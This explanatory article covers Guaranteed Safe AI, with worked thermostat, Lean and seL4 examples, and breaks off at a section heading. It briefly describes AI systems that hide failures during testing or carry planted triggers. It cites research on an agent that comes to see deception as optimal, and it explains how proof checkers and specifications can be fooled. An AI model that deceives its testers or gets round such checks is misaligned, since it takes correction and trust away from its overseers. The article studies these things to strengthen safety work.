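# Guaranteed Safe AI: the world model, the safety specification and the verifier, and which is hardest to build outside mathematics

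## What Guaranteed Safe AI proposes

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that it will stay within stated limits or a firm ceiling on the probability that it will leave them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper of May 2024, gave the family its name. The seventeen authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They argue that a dangerous AI system should act only under such a guarantee, and that the guarantee rests on three parts:

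- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what may happen in the world as a result of what the AI does.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in terms of the world model.
- The *verifier* is a procedure that proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or soundly bounds the probability that it does.

The world model, the safety specification and the verifier are all separate from the AI whose behaviour they govern. That AI may be a neural network that nobody understands, and its weights may contain some model of the world, but the guarantee relies on a separate world model that people can ideally read and criticise. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview, the co-author Nora Ammann compared the arrangement to a gate. The AI proposes an action or a plan, which is carried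 out only if the verifier confirms that the chance of harm is below a threshold. A system that makes this check is called a *gatekeeper*. People have to choose the threshold and write the specification, and Ammann would rather see societies do so openly than have one research team decide that its product is safe enough.

### Why testing is not enough

AI developers mostly establish safety by testing. They search for inputs that make a system misbehave, train the bad behaviour away, and search again. This cannot rule out failures, because nobody can try every input. Even in the easiest case, where a system fails at random with the same small chance on every use, a tester needs about three million uses in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that this chance is below one in a million. The result also covers only uses like those in the test.

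Ammann gave two reasons why advanced AI is not the easiest case for testing. First, a system may behave well during testing and badly afterwards, either because it conceals its failures or because someone has planted a hidden trigger in it. Second, a powerful system changes the world it works in, so the conditions it is used in become less like those it was tested in.

Other branches of engineering have met a milder version of this problem and largely solved it. According to Ammann, about a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now guarantee that a particular bridge has a very small, calibrated probability of falling in the next ten years, provided nobody loads it beyond a stated weight. They can do this because they have a theory of loads and materials as well as a record of bridges that stood.

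### Where the proposal came from

Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, traces the paper to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where several of its future authors noticed that their research agendas were converging. Sanjit Seshia had worked on formal verification (proving properties of hardware and software mathematically) for systems with learned components. Christian Szegedy wanted machines to translate ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Bengio hoped to derive safety bounds from probabilities assigned to rival theories of the world. David Dalrymple wanted to check an AI's plans against a large, readable world model, an idea that a British research programme later funded.

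Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the boldest statement in *Provably Safe Systems*, calling proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They built on *proof-carrying code*, from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will meet certain requirements, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They noted that Russell had already argued for using this in AI safety. They argue that a person can accept a proof from an AI that nobody trusts, because no system can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes, and checking a proof takes little computation. The person needs a *proof certificate*, a record of the proof that a small, trusted program can check regardless of who found the proof.

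Dalrymple and his co-authors do not claim that the three-part structure is new. Control engineers have long combined a model of a machine, a requirement and a calculation that checks whether the modelled machine meets the requirement. The new elements are the demand that highly capable AI meet the same standard and the hope that AI itself will make the standard practical to meet.

### The formal definition

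An appendix to the paper defines the idea in symbols. Slightly simplified, it goes like this.

A *policy*, π, is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. The world model W takes a policy and returns W(π), a set of probability distributions over the courses that events may take. The specification φ gives each course of events a value from 0, unacceptable, to 1, fully acceptable. The verifier then tries to establish that

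for every distribution P in W(π), the expected value of φ under P is at least 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk that people have agreed to tolerate. The policies for which this holds make up the *permissible set*, and the system may run a policy only if the verifier has shown that it belongs there. If φ takes only the values 0 and 1, the condition is simply that the probability of an unacceptable course of events is at most δ.

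The verifier may fail to recognise that a policy is safe, which loses a usable policy but harms nobody. It must never approve a policy that is unsafe according to the world model W and the safety specification φ.

The world model should return a set of probability distributions. A single distribution would be simpler, but it would force the modeller to put a probability on everything, including things nobody has any idea about. The set allows for uncertainty without assigned probabilities, called *Knightian uncertainty* after the economist Frank Knight. The guarantee must then hold for every distribution in the set, likely or not.

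### From proof to estimate

Critics have often taken "guaranteed" to mean "certain". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a co-author's reply, says this reading sets up a false choice between total certainty and guesswork, and distinguishes three kinds of result.

The strongest guarantee is a yes-or-no proof, for instance that two subsystems will never operate at the same time. A *sound bound* is a proof about a probability, for instance that the chance of a component's temperature exceeding 15 °C is at most 1%. Within the model, the true chance cannot be higher than the bound, though it may be far lower. The weakest is a proof of *asymptotic convergence*, which shows that a computed estimate of the risk would approach a correct bound if the computation ran for ever. An estimate from a finite run has no guarantee, because the search may have missed a whole cluster of dangerous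 possibilities.

Bengio's agenda belongs mostly at this weaker end. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) proposed basing guarantees on Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities of rival hypotheses given the data. Bengio's essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* focuses mainly on the danger of a superintelligent system that is confidently wrong about the harm an action will do. A system that keeps considering many hypotheses is less likely to make that mistake. But when someone must make a decision now, it is a stretch to call an estimate that will eventually be right a guarantee.

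### The three scales

The paper ranks the ways of building each part. A higher level gives more assurance and is usually harder to reach.

Guaranteed Safe AI ranks world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, only the assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 2 a learning system produces explicit causal models, which people can compare with those in the scientific literature. At level 3 human experts have audited the model, and at level 4 a formal proof connects it to the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the policy must be safe in every possible world. Few useful policies that act on the physical world meet that requirement.

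Guaranteed Safe AI ranks specifications from 0, meaning no specification, to 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every situation. Nobody is close to 7, and most uses do not require it. Lower levels rely on a trained model to judge what is harmful, while higher levels use formal statements that people can audit. It ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with testing at the lower levels, asymptotic convergence at 6 and 7, and sound bounds at 8 and 9.

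By definition, a system at level 0 on any of the scales does not qualify as Guaranteed Safe AI, because it lacks a required part. The top level of the world-model scale does qualify although it has no world model, because it makes one unnecessary. The definition also requires the verifier to deliver a quantitative guarantee. The kinds listed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* begin at level 6, so testing alone does not qualify, however thorough. Developers may mix levels, which Ammann counts among the approach's attractions. For example, one world model can include a rigorous model of a computer chip and a merely cautious one of the weather.

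### An example: heating a room

A thermostat is simple enough to show the whole scheme at work. Let T be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius. Once a minute a controller reads it. If T is below 20, the controller warms the room by 1 degree; otherwise it cools the room by 1 degree. Draughts, sunshine and visitors add a disturbance d, which is never more than 0.5 degrees in either direction. So the next temperature is

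T + 1 + d if T is below 20, and T − 1 + d if T is 20 or more.

The specification requires a temperature between 18 and 22 at all times.

Suppose the room starts somewhere between 18.5 and 21.5. Then it never leaves that range, and the proof has two cases.

1. If T is at least 18.5 but below 20, the next temperature is at least 18.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 19, and it is below 20 + 1 + 0.5 = 21.5.
2. If T is between 20 and 21.5, the next temperature is at least 20 − 1 − 0.5 = 18.5, and at most 21.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 21.

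Either way, the room is still between 18.5 and 21.5 a minute later, so the same reasoning applies to every later minute. Since this range lies inside 18 to 22, the controller will always meet the specification. Watching the thermometer for a year would establish this only for that year.

In the definition's terms, the controller's rule is π. The set W(π) has one member for each sequence of disturbances that stays within 0.5, and each member puts all its probability on the single history that its sequence produces. No member is likelier than another, so the uncertainty is purely Knightian. The specification φ is 1 for a history that stays between 18 and 22 and 0 for any other. Its lowest value over the set is 1, so π is permissible even when δ is zero. The certificate is the range from 18.5 to 21.5. In a larger system, finding such a range might take great ingenuity, but checking it would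 still be routine.

The world model is wrong if somebody opens a window in January and the disturbance becomes −2.5 degrees a minute. At 20 degrees, the controller cools the room by 1 degree and the wind cools it by another 2.5, leaving it at 16.5. The heater then adds 1 degree a minute while the wind removes 2.5, so the room falls to 15 degrees after one more minute and 13.5 after two.

Suppose instead that the window stays shut and the room stays comfortable, but a water pipe freezes and bursts in the unheated attic above. The model of the room was correct in every detail, but the specification was incomplete. It covered only the room's temperature, and the owner also cared about the pipe.

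The proof remains valid in both cases, because it established only that the room stays between 18 and 22 if no disturbance exceeds 0.5. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no intelligence can fake a proof, but an adversary can still look for a false premise.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) raises this objection to the whole framework. If the models an agent can consider exclude the truth, a policy may pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. The paper also describes how an agent can become locked into a mistaken belief, such as that its deception is unlikely to be detected, which makes deception appear optimal. The objection is correct about wrong models in general, but this mechanism is less of a threat to the 2024 proposal, which places the decisive model outside the agent, where people can inspect it. *Epistemic Traps* goes too far in claiming that the framework cannot account for the limits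 of knowledge, since sets of distributions are a way to do so. They fail when the truth lies outside the set, as an open window lies outside the set of disturbances up to 0.5.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but is not proved. For the room, it includes the bound on the disturbance, the specification, the thermometer, the heater, the program that checked the proof, and the assumption that the box on the wall follows the rule π. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions under which the guarantee is meant to hold, in this case that the room's windows are shut.

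### Being wrong on the safe side

A world model has to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it must allow everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so that whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. It does not have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that places a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees, which can be accurate while leaving the actual value vague. Starting conditions don't have to be exact either. The proof about the room only needed the starting temperature to be between 18.5 and 21.5.

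Wider safety margins make a system harder to prove safe. The thermostat's proof holds for any disturbance up to 1 degree. At 1.1 it fails, because a room at 20 could drop to 17.9. If the modeller widens the bound to 2.5 to cover open windows, the verifier will correctly reject the controller, because the heater is too weak to offset a disturbance that large. The owner must then improve the heating system or lock the window. A model that is too cautious is useless. Ammann gives the example of a toxicity model so uncertain about every substance that it would rule out making any of them.

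A modeller can often do better by using probabilities where there is evidence for them and Knightian uncertainty elsewhere. For example, the modeller might know from experience that somebody opens the window in at most one minute out of a thousand, but know only that the wind will then lower the temperature by between 0 and 5 degrees. The set of distributions in the formal definition can represent both kinds of knowledge.

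For most of the world, nobody has proved that the model is an overapproximation. The reply to the critics mentions Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers had trouble simulating the contact between the soft rubber and the ball. They modelled it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had certified how large the error could be. In such cases the paper calls for further defences while the system is running.

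A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold. At 20 degrees the thermostat cools, and according to the model the next reading must be between 18.5 and 19.5. If it is 18.3, the room is still within the specification, but the model rules out that reading, so the monitor can raise an alarm before any harm is done. If the window is wide open and the reading drops straight from 20 to 16.5, the alarm comes a minute too late. Monitors therefore help with errors in the world model that can be detected before they cause harm. They can't detect that the specification leaves something out. For example, every reading from the room agrees with the model while the pipe in the attic freezes.

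A *backup controller* is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the main one can no longer be shown safe. It also lets an untrusted AI do useful work. Suppose a neural network runs the heating, warming the room when electricity is cheap, and the thermostat serves as its backup. From any temperature between 18 and 22 degrees, the thermostat brings the room back to between 18.5 and 21.5 within a minute. The gatekeeper therefore only has to check that each move the network proposes will leave the room between 18 and 22, whatever the disturbance. At 21 degrees, a proposal to do nothing passes, since the room can reach at most 21.5. A proposal to warm the room by 1 degree could take it to 22.5, so the gatekeeper blocks it and the thermostat acts instead.

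Nobody had to understand the network for this scheme to work. Engineers call a general form of it the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier only has to check, a couple of steps ahead, that the system stays in states from which the backup can recover. The scheme requires a trustworthy backup and a world model good enough to identify those states.

### Errors add up over time

Looking only a little way ahead has another advantage. Suppose that at each step there is a chance e that the world model goes wrong, given that it has been right so far. The chance that it stays right for n steps is then

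(1 − e)^n.

If the chance of error per step, e, is 0.001, the model has a 99% chance of staying right over 10 steps, about 90% over 100, and about 37% over 1,000. For the thermostat, 1,000 steps take less than seventeen hours. To keep the chance at 99% over 1,000 steps, e would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying a system for a limited time. When the time is up, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period makes each verification easier but leaves less time to complete the next. Critics object that guarantees over short periods are of little practical use. The backup scheme is a fair answer to them, at least where a safe mode exists. A heating system can stop for an hour, for example, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Repeating the verification does not by itself reduce the total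 risk given by the formula. If the verifier uses the same model each time and nobody checks that model against the world between verifications, a hundred periods of ten steps carry the same total risk as one period of a thousand steps.

### Which part is hardest to build?

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the really hard steps were generating the code and proving that it meets its specification. They expected humans to keep deciding what to specify, with help from AI. The critic Andrew Dickson grants that AI will probably help with theorem-proving, but thinks many of the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to Dickson's essay at length.

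In the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, one sceptic thought that an interpretable model able to predict the world as well as the AI does was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour to build it. For example, a gatekeeper for computer code would need a world model that could distinguish harmless programs from programs that exploit a flaw nobody has yet discovered. To be safe, a gatekeeper that couldn't tell them apart would have to block all code. The sceptic argued that telling them apart takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

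A defender replied that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification, over the range of things the AI may do. Cryptographers, for example, prove a protocol secure under stated assumptions without a theory of the people who use it, and engineers show that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. The sceptic answered that those few variables may depend on anything that lies between them and the AI's actions, and that where they do not, existing tools are already enough. The interesting cases are those that today's tools cannot check but a new world model could. The defender proposed a model of the human body detailed enough to show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, but nobody had such a model.

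Much of the work on learning such models is still at the proposal stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn world models that can be formally analysed. It cites results that make it possible to measure the error of a learned abstraction, but presents the combination as a vision for the next generation of agents.

Goldhaber, who had thought mostly about world models, told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "really uncertain where the constraint is". The constraint might equally be the specification, since somebody has to formally define what it means for an AI system to harm a human being.

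The dispute may have no general answer. The reply to the critics recommends the approach for domains that have a solid science behind them, no chaotic dynamics, and little dependence on one person's decisions. Its examples include electrical grids and supply chains, while chatbots are out of reach. Goldhaber would say "not yet" of chatbots, and hopes to start with infrastructure and software and expand to other domains as the models improve. In the example of the room, a child could check the proof, a careful owner could have found out about the window, and anyone who thought only about the room would have missed the pipe. It remains an open question which of the three parts is hardest to build, and whether the answer changes from one domain to the next.

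## Pure mathematics: a proof checked in Lean

Pure mathematics is the best case for a guarantee, because a mathematical object has only the properties that follow from its definition. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Most projects build on Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and theorems.

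The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI have counterparts in Lean:

- Axioms and definitions stand where the world model would.
- The statement of the theorem is the safety specification.
- The verifier is Lean's *kernel*, a small program that accepts or rejects proofs.

The proof corresponds to the plan that an untrusted AI proposes. It can come from any source because Lean's kernel checks it. The kernel either accepts or rejects the proof, and an accepted proof is the strongest kind of guarantee.

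### How the kernel checks a proof

A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd therefore has to supply a value of k and show that 3 = 2k + 1. Suppose an AI submits k = 1.

1. The kernel replaces "3 is odd" with its definition: for some k, 3 = 2k + 1.
2. It confirms that 1 is a whole number and puts it in place of k, which leaves 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.
3. It works out the right-hand side from the definitions of multiplication and addition, and gets 3.
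4. The two sides are identical, so it accepts the proof.

If the AI submits k = 2, the third step gives 5 and the kernel rejects the proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses this failed proof to show audiences that they need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation.

Calculation alone cannot settle a statement about infinitely many numbers, such as "if n is odd, then n + 1 is even". The proof of this statement is a recipe that works for every odd number. Given any n and k with n = 2k + 1, it produces an m with n + 1 = 2m. It sets m = k + 1. Replacing n by 2k + 1 turns the left-hand side into 2k + 2, which equals 2(k + 1) by a law of arithmetic already in Mathlib. Without trying any value of n, the kernel checks that the recipe uses only what it was given and that the law, applied to these expressions, yields exactly the equation the proof needs.

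Longer proofs need more steps of the same kind. The finished proof serves as the proof certificate.

### Why there is no world to model

The thermostat's guarantee depended on a claim about a real room, and an open window made that claim false. Lean defines the whole numbers by starting with 0 and giving every number a next one. The proof is about the numbers defined this way, not a separate object that might behave differently, so there is no gap between model and reality to measure. The proof therefore needs no safety margin, runtime monitor or expiry date.

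The only part of the world model left is the axioms. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal. If the axioms contradicted each other, every statement would have a proof, including false ones. Mathematicians have relied on similar assumptions for about a century without finding a contradiction. Lean can also list the axioms behind any theorem, so a user can check whether someone has added an extra one.

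### How cheap proofs have become

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected finding proofs to be among the hardest steps. Finding proofs has since become much easier in pure mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A reviewer had found a gap in an earlier version, and repairing it took a year. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has funding from 2024 to 2029 to lead a project to prove the theorem in Lean, and the funded work still assumes some deep results from before 1990.

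The AI company Anthropic had a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of copies of its model Claude worked in parallel and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments). The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so that agents can work on them separately. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a record of the run, says that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

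Two months later the company Axiom Math finished a larger formalization in Lean, the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the building blocks of the rest. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines (Axiom, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors.

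The work exposed errors in the published arguments, mostly misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The worst was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result on which the classification depends. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way. The faulty proof had gone uncorrected for forty years, so in this field the machine check is stricter than the human check it supplements.

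Checking is routine but no longer always quick. Building the Fermat proof from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger, whose post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains how to read such announcements, to look at the proof. His own computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a bigger one.

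### Bugs in the verifier

The kernel is a program and can contain mistakes. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The kernel accepted the invalid disproof. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a complicated kind of definition in which the kernel discarded certain unused parts without checking them. An invalid expression hidden there could produce a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a bug report.

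Careful users also run an independent checker, a second kernel written by someone else. The main independent checker, nanoda, should have caught the false proof, but a week-old version accepted it too because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had just fixed. Lawrence Paulson, a veteran of rival proof assistants, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down as well.

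There is better evidence for using a second checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more, and nanoda caught all of them. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, so Paulson's point about false proofs in ordinary use stands. But the Collatz proof had to exploit two different bugs at once, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

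*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, and proved that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A faulty compiler could also make a correct program run incorrectly, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a language whose compiler is unlikely to have the same fault. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

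A false proof can also bypass the kernel, because Lean lets a proof run a calculation as compiled code and accept the result without the kernel checking it. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its definition, and uses the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Printing the axioms the proof relied on revealed the trick, because trusting compiled code adds an axiom.

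The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem statement in a separate file. The tool then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by every chosen kernel. This is a precaution so far, since Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

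### Proving the wrong thing

None of these checks shows that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Xena gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but lets a, b and c be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. This kind of mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and somebody will eventually notice. Misstating a theorem in a way that makes it easier to prove is more dangerous.

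That happened in November 2025 with problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is to determine when every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain given numbers. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a proof within hours and wrote it in Lean. As posts announcing the solution spread, Buzzard asked in the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn and Buzzard, 2025) for someone to confirm the statement before everyone got carried away. He suspected a fault in an existing Lean version.

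The error predated the Lean statement. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether sums of distinct terms of a sequence cover all the whole numbers. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as noting that nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the weaker version. Harmonic's Boris Alexeev believed that the Lean statement faithfully captured the problem as the website gave it, so comparing the two would not have revealed the omission. To find it, a reader had to know what Erdős intended.

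A deliberate misstatement can be very hard to spot. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) builds a fake version that exploits the way subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so that 6 − 20 = 0. In effect, the fake version requires primes p and q with p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy it for every even n from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true, even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

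In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of these, according to Xena's author, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. A reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" may assume that the code includes the main theorem.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the argument in the written paper. It also proves that no algorithm can, in general, resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose. These findings are a good reason not to treat a Lean proof as a check on the accompanying paper. They matter less for the theorem, which can rest on the formal proof alone once people have confirmed that the formal statement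 matches the intended one.

How hard it is to confirm a statement depends on the definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. The 13 million lines behind it include restricted versions of several famous theorems. Anthropic warns against citing these as the general theorems, but they can't weaken the final result. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

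He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. The proof is some evidence, because if the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and unprovable. But a definition loose enough to let in groups that do not belong could make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the error.

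Most of the remaining risk is therefore in the specification. Extra kernels make a false proof less likely to get through, but they all check it against the same statement, so they cannot detect that the statement fails to express the intended theorem. It helps if whoever writes the statement has no part in proving it. In July 2026 the developer yawara submitted a proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major part of the classification of finite simple groups, against a statement that the organisers of a public benchmark had written independently. People still have to read such statements, and some are already very long. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

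## Software: the seL4 kernel and AI-written verified code

A computer program is almost a mathematical object. Its text determines what it should do with every input, so people can prove theorems about it and let a computer check the proofs. But the program runs on a physical machine, which may not behave as the proofs assume.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a *microkernel*. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the processor and memory and stops programs from interfering with one another. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full control of the machine. A conventional kernel typically has about a thousand times as much code (Heiser, *seL4*, 2026). The small size made a complete proof feasible.

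### From the specification to the binary

In 2009 researchers at the Australian institute NICTA used a method called *refinement* to prove that seL4's C code follows an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. A detailed description of a system refines an abstract one if it allows nothing that the abstract one forbids. For example, if the specification lets a kernel run any waiting program next, code that always picks the program that has waited longest refines it, because that choice is always one of those allowed.

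The proof now forms a chain. The binary, the machine code that the processor runs, matches the C code, which refines an executable specification, which in turn refines the abstract one. The abstract specification implies that no program can read or change data without authorisation. Because the proof covers the binary, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, some processors and configurations still lack some of these properties. In 2026 the Foundation reported that the proof of isolation between programs was complete for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones.

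Proving the kernel correct took much more work than writing it. The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Its proof ran to 200,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives later figures of about 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of C. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and improving the tools took another nine.

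Fisher and her co-authors attribute part of the effort to the specification. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took only three person-years. Its short specification requires the compiled program to behave as the source program does, but what a kernel should do cannot be stated so briefly.

### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on a mathematical model of how the processor and memory behave. This is the world model. The abstract specification and the security properties are the safety specification, and the verifier is mainly Isabelle, a proof checker older than Lean. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the points at which the model might not match the machine:

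- **Hardware.** The processor works as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware, are correct.
- **Boot code.** The proof begins once the kernel is in memory in a consistent state. It leaves out the roughly 1,200 lines that bring this about.
- **Memory access.** Only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly. Many disk and network devices can also do so, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.
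- **Information channels.** The model includes every way in which one program could learn another's secrets. The Foundation knows that this is untrue.

This proof does not cover a misbehaving disk controller, just as the thermostat's model did not cover the open window. The remedy is also similar. Engineers must leave such devices out of the system or verify the software that drives them.

The Foundation advises people who are worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead. Even so, reviewing a few hundred lines of assembly code and a short list of assumptions is much less work than reviewing a whole kernel. The Foundation thinks further proofs could remove most of the assumptions, although no proof can stop a cosmic ray from changing a bit in memory.

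Experience with CompCert supports the Foundation's advice. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his automatic testing tool had found in C compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. The other compilers all had bugs in their middle stages, but testing that used about six years of processor time found none in CompCert's.

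### An attack on verified aircraft

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested verified software on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS. It first gave professional attackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, and fly it themselves.

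Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. They proved that the software was free of a large class of memory errors, that it would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The attackers had another six weeks, with full access to the source code, and could not break in.

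For the next, harder test, the engineers installed seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided the software into two compartments, one for the critical code and one for Linux and an unverified camera application. Boeing set up its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots, in a similar way. This time the attackers received administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as though they had already broken into it. In six weeks they failed to get out of the compartment or to disrupt the flight of either aircraft. During one flight, they attacked from on board the quadcopter and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

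The attackers' failure after six weeks is still only evidence from testing, and they might have succeeded with more time. The improvement over the first round is impressive, but not all of it came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so requiring credentials would have helped even without them. The programme also assumed correct hardware and excluded physical attacks, and its proofs do not prevent radio jamming.

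In the last phase, the engineers added a verified geofence, which overrides the other software to keep the helicopter inside a set area. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave that area. "Stay inside this area" is a far easier specification to write than a complete description of a kernel.

### When the hardware departs from the model

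The confidentiality proof for seL4 does not cover timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs may share. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data and wait for another program to read from memory, which pushes some of that data out. The spying program then reads its data again and times each read. The slow reads show which part of memory the other program used, and if that depended on a secret key, they also reveal something about the key.

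The seL4 proof remains valid even when programs affect each other's timing, because its model contains no clock. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on "time protection", which would prevent such effects.

In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells disturbs the neighbouring rows and can flip a bit there. A program could then alter memory it has no right to touch, using only reads it is allowed to make. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

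If the model allowed any bit to change at any time, hardly anything would be provable. Somebody has to improve the hardware instead, as with the thermostat's weak heater. Dalrymple and his co-authors propose starting with simple components, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, and combining them into larger systems.

### A bug underneath a proof

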